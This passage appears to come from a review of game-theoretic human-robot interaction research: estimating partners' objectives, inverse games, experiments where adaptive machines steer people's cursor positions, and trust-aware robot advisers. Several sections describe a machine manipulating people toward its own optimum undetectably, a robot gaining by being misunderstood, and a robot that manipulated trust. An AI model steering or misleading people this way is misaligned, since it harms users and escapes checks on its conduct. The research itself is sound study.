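That is the idea behind N-PACE, which Soltanian and Zhang (2026) present in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*. It extends their linear-quadratic method from *PACE* (2025), which is unrelated to the PACE that Biswas and colleagues compared with NestRL. Each agent knows its own objective and keeps two running estimates, one of the partner's objective and one of what the partner currently believes about its own. At every time step it does the following:

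1. It solves the game using its own true objective and its estimate of the partner's, and acts on the result.
2. It predicts the partner's action, given what the partner seems to believe.
3. It observes what the partner does and corrects its estimate of the partner's objective.
4. It updates its estimate of the partner's belief, by working out what the partner would have learned from its own action.

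Cars and aircraft have nonlinear dynamics, so the algorithm approximates the game as a linear-quadratic one around the current predicted path, solves the approximation, and updates the path. It repeats these steps until the path stops changing.

Both N-PACE and the usual method correct an estimate θ̂ of the partner's objective by gradient descent:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ − α × (predicted action − observed action) × (change in predicted action per unit of θ̂).

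The usual method predicts the partner's actions as if the partner knew the agent's true objective, while N-PACE predicts them from an estimate of what the partner believes that objective to be.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that this difference can decide whether learning works at all. Their proof covers games in which an agent's action depends linearly on its own objective, as it does when the objective is a position to reach. A simplified version, with single numbers and no noise, shows why. Let e_H be the error in the robot's estimate of the person's objective and e_R the error in the person's estimate of the robot's. Let m be how strongly an agent's action depends on its own objective, and c how strongly it depends on its belief about the other's. One step of learning changes the robot's error as follows:

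- N-PACE: e_H becomes (1 − αm²) e_H.
- Informed partner assumed: e_H becomes (1 − αm²) e_H − αmc e_R.

With N-PACE, the error shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step, provided α is small. With the usual method, the partner's error also affects the robot's. For example, suppose m = 1, c = 1.5 and α = 0.1, and the robot's error starts at 10 and the person's at −10. After one step, the robot's error is 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, and the person's is −10.5. Both keep growing by 5% per step, and a smaller α would slow the growth but not stop it.

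This happens when people's actions depend more on what they believe about their partner than on what they want. In the one-variable game, what they want matters more. Near the equilibrium, increasing a player's own weight by one unit raises their gain by about 1/3, while the same increase in the weight they believe their partner has lowers it by about 1/6. As a result, if the person and the robot above keep misreading each other, their mistakes shrink and both gains approach 1. So the usual assumption is harmless in some tasks, at least if there is time to recover from the early errors.

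Soltanian and Zhang simulated a fast task in which a person and an autopilot have five seconds to land a small spacecraft together. The person controls the rotation and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, while the autopilot controls the thrust and knows only the vertical position. Unlike in an assistance game, each side has information the other lacks. When each assumed that the other knew the whole target, their estimates overshot and the craft landed in the wrong place. With N-PACE, the craft came much closer to the target and to the path that fully informed players would have taken, and both sides' costs were lower.

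They also simulated 300 encounters between two cars at an intersection. Neither car knew how much weight the other gave to keeping a safe distance. In one condition, the cars did not estimate each other's weights and planned for the worst possible partner. In another, they used N-PACE with an added cost, η(θ̂ − θ)², that penalizes a car when the other misestimates its weight. Here θ is the car's true weight, θ̂ is the estimate the other car will have after seeing its next action, and η sets the size of the penalty.

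| What the cars do | Collisions | Average time to cross (s) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know each other's weights | 0 | 1.497 | 5.00 |
| Assume the other knows theirs | 13 | 1.593 | 4.92 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 | 4.86 |
| N-PACE, signalling (η = 1) | 0 | 1.499 | 5.44 |
| Prepare for the worst | 2 | 1.651 | 6.23 |

Collisions were rare in every condition, so the difference between four and none could be luck. The crossing times are more convincing. The signalling cars crossed almost as fast as cars with nothing to learn, but used about 12% more control effort than cars running N-PACE alone. Like the cook who waited so the robot would infer a sandwich, they gave up a little immediate efficiency to make their goals clearer.

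Soltanian and Zhang prove that raising η never makes the partner's next estimate worse. They title this result "Intent communication never hurts", but it covers only the accuracy of the estimate. When interests differ, a player can lower its own cost by being misunderstood. In the earlier one-variable game, if the robot could convince the person that it didn't care about the error at all, the person would raise their gain to 1.73 and the robot could stop pushing. The robot's cost would fall from 1 to 0.87, while the person's would rise from 1 to 1.73. An extra cost for being misunderstood would remove this incentive to mislead only if the designer included it and made it large enough. The incentive doesn't arise in an assistance game, because the payoffs are shared.

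N-PACE also requires a model of how the partner learns. In simulated lane merging, it still recovered the other car's true weight with errors of up to 70% in the partner's assumed initial belief, and with errors of up to 55% in the partner's assumed initial uncertainty. With larger errors in the initial belief, it began to diverge. Nobody has shown that real people fall within these limits. All the partners in these tests were simulated, including the person landing the spacecraft, and Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that a human partner's way of learning may be unknown.

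### Predicting what the person expects

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AToM*, try to get by without knowing how people learn. AToM stands for adaptive theory of mind, after the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others think and intend. The robot has to predict where a person will walk. If the person's path depends on what they expect the robot to do, and the robot's plan depends on the person's path, each prediction contains the other. (Level-k models cut off this regress after a fixed number of steps.)

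Liao and colleagues break the loop by separating the robot's real plan from the plan that the person imagines. They assume that the person imagines a small game in which everybody wants to reach a goal without coming too close to anyone else. Each player in this game has a top speed and a preferred distance. The robot solves the game for a Nash equilibrium, which gives both the person's path and the path they expect the robot to take, and then plans its own route around the person's path. After each step, it compares both predicted paths with what happened and adjusts the speeds and distances using an unscented Kalman filter, a method for tracking hidden quantities through noisy, nonlinear measurements. The filter lets these quantities change over time, so the method doesn't require the person to have a fixed type.

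In one simulation, a person and a robot had to pass through a narrow doorway in each of 15 rounds. The simulated person's behaviour changed from conservative to cooperative to aggressive. A robot that used a standard model, in which people are drawn to their goals and repelled by obstacles, collided with the person in seven rounds. The AToM robot waited when it needed to and reached its goal faster. In two other scenarios, AToM was the only one of five methods whose predictions improved from round to round.

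Ten people with no experience of the robot then each walked through a real doorway with it 20 times, without a collision. One person always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11, then began giving way after round 15. The robot became more efficient whenever someone behaved consistently. The study had no comparison method, so it doesn't show how much the model of the person's expectations contributed.

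Liao and colleagues also interpret the improving predictions as evidence that people were forming more accurate beliefs about the robot. The simulations can't support this, because the simulated people followed scripts and had no beliefs. The filter also adjusts the imagined robot to match the real one, so the two would tend to converge even if a real person had learned nothing. Testing the interpretation would require asking people what they expected the robot to do.

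### One motion, many goals

All these methods infer what someone wants from how they move. Inverse game theory studies when that is possible. Suppose an observer has recorded the person and the robot in the one-variable game for as long as they like and knows that both gains are exactly 1. Allow for the possibility that the person also minds the robot's effort, by a weight r for each unit of u_R², while still minding their own by a weight of 1. The equilibrium condition becomes

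q_H + r p_R² = p_H² + 2p_H p_R,

which, with both gains equal to 1, is q_H + r = 3. A selfish person with q_H = 3 and r = 0 fits the recording perfectly. So does a considerate person with q_H = 2 and r = 1, who minds the robot's effort as much as their own. More data from the same pair would not help, because both people would move in the same way for ever.

The two people would behave differently from each other with another robot. If the robot doubles its gain to 2, the selfish person's best response is to lower their gain from 1 to 0.65. The considerate person raises theirs to 1.16, because getting the object home sooner spares the robot some work. An engineer who had assumed the wrong type of person would predict a change in the wrong direction.

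In *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) show how to find every cost function that fits a player's observed behavior. The noise in their model grows with the state and with the players' effort, as human movement tends to vary more when people push harder. From 20 simulated recordings of a two-player game with one state variable, they recovered both players' gains to four decimal places. For each player, the cost functions that fitted these gains formed part of a plane. They drew 1,000 cost functions from each player's set, none of them the true one, and all one million pairings reproduced the same strategies.

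Any combination of costs from the players' sets works because each set depends only on the observed strategies, not on the other player's costs. Knowing its own costs exactly therefore doesn't help a robot narrow down the person's. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* adds that the same equilibrium can always arise from costs with no term for the other players' actions. So without further assumptions, watching a pair settle into one steady way of working can't prove that either cares about the other's effort.

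*Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) defines two games as equivalent if their players use the same equilibrium strategies, and its method looks only for a game equivalent to the observed one. Such a game is enough to reproduce the behaviour seen so far, but not to determine what the person wants or predict how they would respond to a different robot.

A fixed end time can help recover the players' costs, because their gains change as the end approaches and each moment adds another equation. Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025) show in *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* that the costs can then sometimes be recovered up to a common scale factor, which does not affect a player's choices. Their guarantee requires each player's inputs to act directly on every state variable. A hand pushing a tool does not meet this condition, because the force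 changes the tool's velocity directly but its position only through the velocity.

Mistakes about the physical set-up make estimates of a person's goal less accurate. If a rail keeps the tool on a straight line and the observer's model leaves out the rail, the person may seem to have a strong preference for straight lines. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, warn of this kind of error and build such constraints into the model. This separates people's choices from the effects of the equipment, but it can also enlarge the set of cost functions that fit the observed behaviour, since behaviour under a constraint may reveal less about preferences.

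Unlike a passive observer, a robot can change its own behaviour and see how the person responds. In the example above, two trials, with gains of 1 and 2, would give two equations, enough to solve for both q_H and r. This works only if the person responds optimally in each trial and keeps the same costs throughout. Musić and Hirche cite experiments by Inga and colleagues in which people's cost functions changed between doing a task manually and sharing control of it, so a robot may change a person's goal by probing for it.

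## Experiments in which a learning machine steers a person

A machine designed only to influence what a person does can also probe them by varying its own behaviour, without estimating their costs. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports tests of three versions of this approach, each on a different group of 20 people. *Scientific Reports* published the work in August 2025, and Chasnov's doctoral dissertation, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (2024), discusses it at greater length.

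### Keeping a bar short

The participants, recruited online in 2020 for a flat payment of $2, moved a cursor or a finger left and right to keep a bar on their screen as small as possible. Their position was h, which ran from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The height of the bar depended on h and on the machine's action m, which they couldn't see. Neither side knew the other's cost function:

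- Person: c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- Machine: c_M = h² + ½m² − hm

The person's cost reaches its minimum of zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's does at h = 0 and m = 0. Each side controls only one of the two numbers.

With m held fixed, the person's cost is lowest where its slope is zero. This gives h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. For the machine, the condition is m − h = 0, so its best response is to copy the person, m = h. At the Nash equilibrium both conditions hold, so h = h/3 − 2/15, which gives h = m = −0.2.

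In the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, the person takes the copying into account. Putting m = h into their cost leaves 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The later experiments aimed at two further equilibria, defined below, and the costs at each outcome follow from the two functions:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
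| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### Why a faster machine helped the person

In the experiment on speed, the machine used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers its cost. Sixty times a second, it moved a fraction α of the way from m to h:

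new m = m − α(m − h).

Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds. At α = 0, the machine held m at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the person immediately.

The machine takes almost four seconds to close half the gap between m and h at α = 0.003, but only about a tenth of a second at α = 0.1. A person who nudges the cursor and watches the bar therefore learns different things in the two cases.

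With the slow machine, the bar shows the person only the effect of their own move, so they settle on the best response to the current m. The machine then drifts towards that value, and the person has to adjust again. If m starts at 0.2, the person moves to −0.07. Once the machine has drifted there, the person moves to −0.16, then to −0.19, and so on towards the Nash equilibrium at −0.2.

With the fast machine, the bar already includes the machine's reaction. When both are at 0.2, moving left would by itself lower the person's cost by 0.27 per unit of distance, but the machine follows, which raises the person's cost by the same amount. The person therefore has no reason to leave 0.2, and has become the leader without needing to know that the machine follows.

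People's median positions matched these predictions. At the slowest speed, they did not differ significantly from the Nash value (P = 0.20), and at the fastest, they did not differ significantly from the Stackelberg value (P = 0.49). At each of these speeds, the median clearly differed from the other equilibrium value. If people had used the same kind of gradient descent as the machine, treating m as fixed at every instant, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where the pair settled. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated person who tries a small move, gives the machine time to react, and then compares the costs.

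The trials at the two extreme speeds are a weak test of the game theory, because the machine followed a fixed rule in both. They show that people can find the lowest point of a curve by moving a cursor along it. The trials at intermediate speeds are more informative, because the person and the machine were both adapting. In those trials, play shifted from one equilibrium towards the other as the machine's speed increased.

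### Speed as a lever, and a map that misleads

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in larger games, with 30 people in each version. In the main version, the person moved a cursor in two dimensions and the AI also chose two numbers. The person's position was (−0.25, −0.25) at the Nash equilibrium and (0.25, 0.25) at the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium. Again, people ended up close to the Nash equilibrium when the AI adapted slowly and close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted fast, and their cost fell as the AI's speed rose.

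The AI's own cost followed a U shape, and was lowest at the middle speed, α = 0.01, where it came close to the optimum of zero. This is because the AI's optimum has everything at zero, halfway between the two equilibria. The game in the original experiment is similar, since the machine's cost is 0.02 at either equilibrium and zero at the midpoint. So, at least in a game laid out like this one, a machine can steer a person towards its own optimum just by learning at the right speed, even though its update rule shows no sign of an attempt to influence people.

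Isa and colleagues also varied what people saw. One group saw a circle whose radius showed their current cost. Another saw a heat map, a 7 × 7 grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the AI kept its current action. The heat map moved people's choices towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed their costs went up.

People did worse with the map, even though it gave them more information about their own objective, because it showed that objective with the AI's current action held fixed. The map was accurate at every instant, but by the time a person had followed it to a lighter patch, the AI had moved. The definition of a Nash equilibrium also holds the other side's action fixed.

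Sampling rate is another possible explanation. The software sampled people's actions 60 times a second in the circle version but only 24 times a second in the map version. If the AI updated once per sample, as in the published algorithm, the same α would make it adapt two and a half times more slowly in real time in the map version. That alone would push play towards the Nash equilibrium. The two versions also used different groups of people, who judged size in one and colour in the other.

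### A machine that predicts the person's reactions

If people gain when they can anticipate the machine, one might expect the machine to gain by anticipating people. In the second experiment of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine learned a conjecture, meaning a belief about how the other side's action will change when its own does. It worked in pairs of 20-second trials:

1. In one trial it followed the rule m = Lh, and in the other m = Lh + δ, so that only the constant differed.
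2. It divided the change in the person's median position by the change in its own, which gave the slope of the person's reaction, K.
3. It worked out its best rule against a person with that reaction, which has the slope (1 − 2K)/(1 − K), and used it in the next pair.

The machine begins by copying the person, with L = 1. A person who minimises their bar then settles at 0.2. If δ is 0.1, their best position moves to 0.183 and the machine ends up at 0.283. The person has moved by −0.017 and the machine by 0.083, so K = −0.2. When the machine pushes right, the person moves slightly left. This brings h closer to zero, which the machine's objective favours, so its best slope rises to 1.4/1.2, or 1.17.

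The person now faces a steeper rule, which makes the machine easier to pull to the right, where they want it, so they move further right. Their reaction slope also changes, so the machine has to estimate it again. Over successive rounds, the machine's slope rises from 1 to 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30. It settles at about 1.35, the positive solution of 2L² + L − 5 = 0, where another round would leave it unchanged.

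This is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, which means that each side's conjecture about the other matches the other's actual policy, and each side's policy is the best response given its conjecture. A Nash equilibrium does not require beliefs about the other side's reactions to be correct.

This ends up raising the machine's own cost. If the person kept reacting as they did at first, moving from a slope of 1 to 1.17 would lower the machine's cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195. Because the person re-optimises, the cost instead rises to 0.0305, and at the equilibrium it reaches 0.043, more than double its value when the machine merely copied. Each update is optimal against the reactions the machine has just measured, but the person's reactions change once the update is made. The measured costs also shifted in favour of the people and against the machine. Chasnov writes in the dissertation's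 discussion that machines can do better by anticipating human reactions, which is hard to reconcile with either the calculation or the data.

The machine's final slope and its final estimate of the person's slope did not differ significantly from the values the theory predicted, but the final actions of both the person and the machine did (P = 0.02 for each). The actions had moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium toward the new one but had not reached it.

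Chasnov and colleagues think the matching slopes suggest that both people and machines had formed consistent conjectures, but the people may have had none. Keeping the bar short under each of the machine's rules would produce the predicted reaction slope, and a person could do that without suspecting that a reaction was involved.

### A machine that adjusts its own rule

A leader in a Stackelberg game commits to an action. In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower picks the best response to it. The leader's best policy and the response to it make up a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

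The prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. If the leader commits to an action, the other prisoner will testify either way, so the leader does best by testifying too, and both serve two years. If the leader can instead commit to the rule "I will do whatever you do", the other prisoner must choose between one year for silence and two for testifying. The other prisoner stays silent, and the leader also serves only one year. In some games, including the bar game, the right rule gets the leader its best possible outcome.

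In the third experiment, the machine again used a rule of the form m = Lh, a straight line through its own optimum at (0, 0), and searched for the best slope without modeling the person. It tried L in one trial and L + Δ in the next, compared its costs, and moved the slope in the direction that had lowered them.

Starting from L = 1, its cost is 0.020 if the person responds optimally. At L = 1.1, the person moves to 0.228 and its cost goes up to 0.026. The cost therefore rises at a rate of about 0.06 per unit of slope, and the machine, which multiplies this rate by 2, lowers L to about 0.88. The person's best response and both sides' costs at several slopes are:

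| Slope of the machine's rule | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| 5/11, about 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.018 |

The slope of 5/11 comes from the person's cost function. Under the rule m = Lh, their cost is a positive multiple of h², plus (2/15 − 22L/75)h, plus 0.096. The linear term gives them a reason to move away from zero, and it vanishes when L = 5/11. At that slope, the person would still like to pull the machine to the right, but it follows just weakly enough that the effort isn't worth it, so they stay at zero, which is the machine's target for them.

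The table also shows that this slope is the worst one for the person. Every line in the family passes through the same point at h = 0, so the person can always choose h = 0 and keep their cost to 0.096. To reach its own optimum, the machine has to find the slope at which the person can do no better than that. The same argument applies to any pair of cost functions, as long as the machine chooses among rules that pass through its own optimum.

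In ten rounds, people's actions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium to near the machine's optimum. People's final positions (P = 0.07), the machine's final positions (P = 0.06) and the machine's cost (P = 0.07) did not differ significantly from zero. However, the final slopes of both sides' policies differed from the predicted values (P = 0.01 for each).

Chasnov suggests that the machine's gradient estimate was biased, because the cost does not change linearly with the slope. Ten rounds may also have been too few. Even with exact gradients, the update rule lowers the slope only to about 0.47 by the tenth round, which is still too high, as the measured slopes were.

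The finding that people's final positions "did not differ significantly" from zero is weak evidence that they reached it. In a test of this type, t equals the effect size times the square root of the number of observations. The 2023 preprint reports a sample of 20, but for one comparison of final slopes it gives t = 22.9 and an effect size of 7.6, which imply about nine observations. The experiment's other tests give similar ratios. A test with nine observations could easily miss a real gap, and the estimated gap between final positions and zero was fairly large, at 0.7 standard deviations. The evidence does support the claim that the machine moved people a long way and got close to its optimum.

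The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because it held in further versions of the experiment. The machine reached its optimum even when it started from L = 0, so at first it didn't respond to the person at all. It also reached optima placed at several other points, and with cost functions that were not quadratic.

Chasnov describes the machine as controlling people's actions without observing them. This is true of the learning step, which uses only the machine's own costs. But to apply the rule m = Lh, the machine must know h at every moment.

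### Finding the person's optimum instead

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) used a closely related method for the opposite purpose. The person and the machine now share one cost, ½h² + ½m², but only the person sees it, this time as the radius of a circle. The machine has to find the minimum from the person's actions alone.

It keeps a running guess at the best pair of actions, (ĥ, m̂), and updates it with two trials per round:

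1. It holds its action at m̂. Wherever the person settles becomes the new ĥ.
2. It moves in step with the person, m = m̂ + (h − ĥ), still using the old guess. Wherever its own action ends up becomes the new m̂.

Suppose the guess starts at ĥ = 0 and m̂ = 0.65. In the first trial, the person stays at 0, which is best for them whatever the machine does. In the second, they can move the machine by moving themselves. They minimise ½h² + ½(h + 0.65)² by going to −0.325, which brings the machine down to 0.325. They accept a worse position to move the machine to a better one, and their move indicates which way the machine should go. The error in m̂ halves every round and is below 0.001 after ten rounds.

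The guess stops changing only when the person has no wish to move away from it under either rule, because neither changing h alone nor changing h and m together would lower their cost. For a smooth, bowl-shaped cost, the only such point is the minimum. The machine doesn't need to know the shape of the cost, so it doesn't matter that many different costs can explain the same behaviour.

Isa and colleagues tested this with 80 people in the one-dimensional game, ten at each of eight starting guesses, and with 20 people in each of three games where one or both sides controlled two numbers. In all four games, the machine's guesses converged on the optimum and closely followed the simulations. People who repeatedly failed an attention check, which asked them to do the same minimising task, could not continue, so the sample left out those least able or willing to behave as the theory assumes.

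These experiments used one of the easiest kinds of cost, because the person's best position never depended on the machine's. Isa and colleagues mention that pilot experiments with the costs from the earlier studies also converged. In a calculation with the person's cost from the bar game, the rule converges to h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the error roughly halves each round. But with the settings used in the experiments, the guesses would diverge if the shared cost were ½h² − 0.9hm + 0.41m², which forms a long, narrow valley. Taking a tenth of each step in m̂ would fix this, but whether smaller steps are needed depends on the cost, which the machine isn't given.

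This is an assistance game, but the machine holds no list of possible goals and no probabilities for them, so it can't leave the true goal out of such a list. However, it can't tell when a person is distracted or making mistakes, and will follow their lead regardless.

### What this means for a misaligned partner

The machine that led people to its own optimum used much the same technique as the one that led them to theirs. Each made its action depend on the person's, changed that dependence from one trial to the next, and learned from the result. In both cases, the person tried to shrink a shape on a screen. Someone being steered would have had little to notice, because the bar on the screen showed the square root of the cost, and its lowest level rose by only about a tenth over the whole session.

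A record of people's behaviour would not have shown a problem either. In theory, the person makes the best available choice in every trial, right up to the machine's optimum, so an observer checking whether people acted in their own interest would conclude that they did. Their loss comes from which options the machine left them, so an observer could detect it only by comparing the rules.

Whether the person is worse off, and by how much, depends on the comparison. Their cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, which is a fifth more than when the machine copied them (0.080) and 60% more than when it tried to predict them. But it is a third less than their cost at the Nash equilibrium (0.144), where the machine's cost is also higher. A company that had replaced a rigid machine with a manipulative one could therefore truthfully report that its users were better off.

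This time, the people in the experiments made the Robinson Crusoe mistake. They saw a bar on the screen but no partner, and they treated whatever moved the bar as part of the environment. A person who knew that the machine was learning might accept a larger bar for a while to teach it a different rule, but that would be difficult without seeing the machine's actions or knowing its goal. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a machine could respond by reasoning one level higher, and so on without end, although they saw nothing like this in their data.

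Chasnov recommends giving people control over policies as well as actions. In the bar game, the person would then set how strongly the machine follows them. They would choose a slope of 7, which lets them stand at 0.1 and pull the machine to 0.7, their optimum. The machine's cost would be 0.185, its highest in any of the outcomes above. The advantage therefore goes to whoever sets the rule, and in this game it is large. If the machine's cost represented something important, such as other people's safety, it would not be obvious that the person should have all of that advantage.

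The most serious limitation of all these studies is that the experimenters prescribed the costs. Participants were told what to minimise, could see it at every moment, and in the bar game received the same payment however well they did. This makes the results easier to interpret, because nobody has to guess what people wanted. But the results only show how people pursue a number on a screen, and people may not pursue their own goals in the same way. A driver or a patient may care about several things at once, get tired, or settle for a result that is good enough. Because the prescribed costs were also fixed while the machine was at work, the experiments can't show whether a machine influences what people want.

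Isa and colleagues propose testing their algorithm next on people walking with mechanical assistance. There is good evidence that walkers minimise the energy they use, and researchers can measure that energy from the walkers' breathing. Isa and colleagues admit that in most other human-robot tasks, the algorithm would run but researchers would have nothing to compare the result against.

That gap is less of an obstacle for a misaligned machine. The machine in the third bar experiment needed its own cost function, the person's current action, and a person who responded sensibly, but it did not need information about what the person wanted. Checking whether the machine had harmed the person would require that information.

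## Value alignment and trust in simulated search missions

In the bar experiments, every participant had the same number to minimise. Shreyas Bhat, X. Jessie Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan instead gave people two conflicting objectives and let them decide how much each one mattered. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a total of 54 students took advice from a robot that might weigh the objectives differently from them.

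### Time or health

The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 buildings for gunmen. A drone scans each building first and reports the chance of a threat. The robot, which also has prior information that the participant lacks, then recommends either going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured vehicle that acts as a shield. A soldier who meets a gunman without the shield loses 5 health points. The participant makes the final decision, so the robot affects the mission only through its advice.

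Both sides want to save health and time. Let w be the weight on health, 1 − w the weight on time, and d the chance of a threat. In a companion simulation, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set the cost of meeting a gunman unprotected at 10 and the cost of using the shield at 10. The expected costs are then:

- With the shield: 10(1 − w).
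- Without it: 10wd.

The shield is the better choice when wd > 1 − w. Suppose the drone reports a 60% chance of a threat (d = 0.6). Someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on health should wait for the shield, because the loss is 3 with it and 4.2 from going straight in. With a weight of 0.5, the losses are 5 and 3, so that person should go straight in. A robot that planned with a weight of 0.5 would therefore give the first person bad advice even if it had perfect information about the danger. It would never recommend the shield, because d would have to be greater than 1.

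### Trust as a state

Researchers had built human trust into robots' planning before. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models trust as the hidden state of a POMDP. The model predicts that people who don't yet trust a table-clearing robot are likely to step in when it reaches for a glass, so the robot starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last. In a test with 20 people and a real robot, people intervened less and teams scored higher than with a robot that went for the most valuable object first. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies a similar model to a robot that can ask its supervisor for help. The paper's estimates suggest that asking for help with a hard task can raise trust, and its trust-aware policy did better than the best policy that ignored trust.

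The Michigan robot uses a model that Yaohui Guo and Yang introduced in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Trust lies between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta distribution, where α adds up the person's good experiences with the robot and β adds up the bad ones. Average trust is α/(α + β).

Suppose α is 6 and β is 4, so trust is 0.6. Suppose also that a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β. One success raises trust to 7/11, or 0.64, and one failure lowers it to 6/12, or 0.5. If α and β were already 60 and 40, a failure would lower trust only to 0.59. The model can reproduce the common findings that failures affect trust more than successes do and that trust becomes more stable with experience. The robot fits the starting values of α and β and the two increments to each person's own ratings.

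A recommendation counts as a success if, given what was in the building, it served the person at least as well as the alternative would have. The person therefore judges advice by its outcome, so good advice can lower trust. For example, if someone puts a weight of 0.9 on health and a building has a 30% chance of containing a gunman, using the shield gives a loss of 1 and going straight in gives an average loss of 2.7. A robot with the same weights therefore recommends the shield. Seven times out of ten there is no gunman, so the shield only wastes time and trust falls. In the simulations, an extremely cautious person ended up with low trust in an equally cautious robot for this reason.

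The update also treats bad luck, poor information and a difference in values as the same kind of failure. Li's rover experiments suggest that people distinguish between them, at least when the robot's motives are visible.

The model fits some people better than others. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 buildings and predicted their trust with a typical error of 0.13. They sorted people into three groups. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" matched the model closely and was generally high, "disbelievers" stayed distrustful throughout, and the trust of "oscillators" changed too rapidly to predict well. The disbelievers had started with lower expectations of automation than the others.

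### Learning the weights from refusals

The robot also needs to predict what the person will do with its advice. It assumes that they follow it with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise decide for themselves, usually choosing what is best under their own weights. If q is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway, they take it with probability t + (1 − t)q. (An earlier robot planned for people who do the opposite of advice they distrust, and Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that it manipulated their trust.)

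The robot infers the weight w by using this rule in reverse. Suppose it considers only two weights, 0.5 and 0.7, and thinks they are equally likely, so the average is 0.6. Trust is 0.5 and the chance of a threat is 60%. At a weight of 0.6, going straight in is slightly better, so the robot recommends that, but the person waits for the shield. Under the simulation settings, people who decide for themselves would choose the shield 77% of the time if their weight were 0.7, but only 12% of the time if it were 0.5. The robot therefore raises its probability that the weight is 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.87. The average rises to 0.67, which is enough for the robot to recommend the shield at the next building with the same risk.

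Obedience is less informative. If the person had gone straight in, the probability would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.60, because they might have been following the advice out of trust. At a trust level of 0.9, it would have risen to just 0.52. So a robot that starts with the wrong weights may be slow to detect the error if its partner is very trusting.

Bhat and colleagues compared three strategies:

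- The non-learner keeps its own fixed weights and assumes that the person shares them.
- The non-adaptive learner infers the person's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but still plans for its own.
- The adaptive learner infers the person's weights and adopts them.

### When adapting helped

Each participant completed three missions, one with each strategy, in varying order. Before each mission, they used a slider to show how much they cared about health and time. After every building, they rated their trust on a slider. The performance score combined the percentages of health and time remaining, weighted by the participant's stated preferences.

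The experiments differed in the robot's starting estimate. In the first, with 30 people, the estimate came from earlier participants in the same task, who mostly cared more about health. In the second, with 24 people, the robot began by treating all weights as equally likely. This uniform estimate also set the fixed weights of the robots that didn't adapt, as Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report on 12 people.

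| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (out of 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
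| Agreements (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (out of 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform estimate, people trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than either of the others, agreed with it more often and were more willing to rely on it. They also found the mission less frustrating and believed they had done better, but their performance scores did not differ significantly. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, a news report on the research, states that team performance improved, but the evidence shows improvement only in perceived performance.

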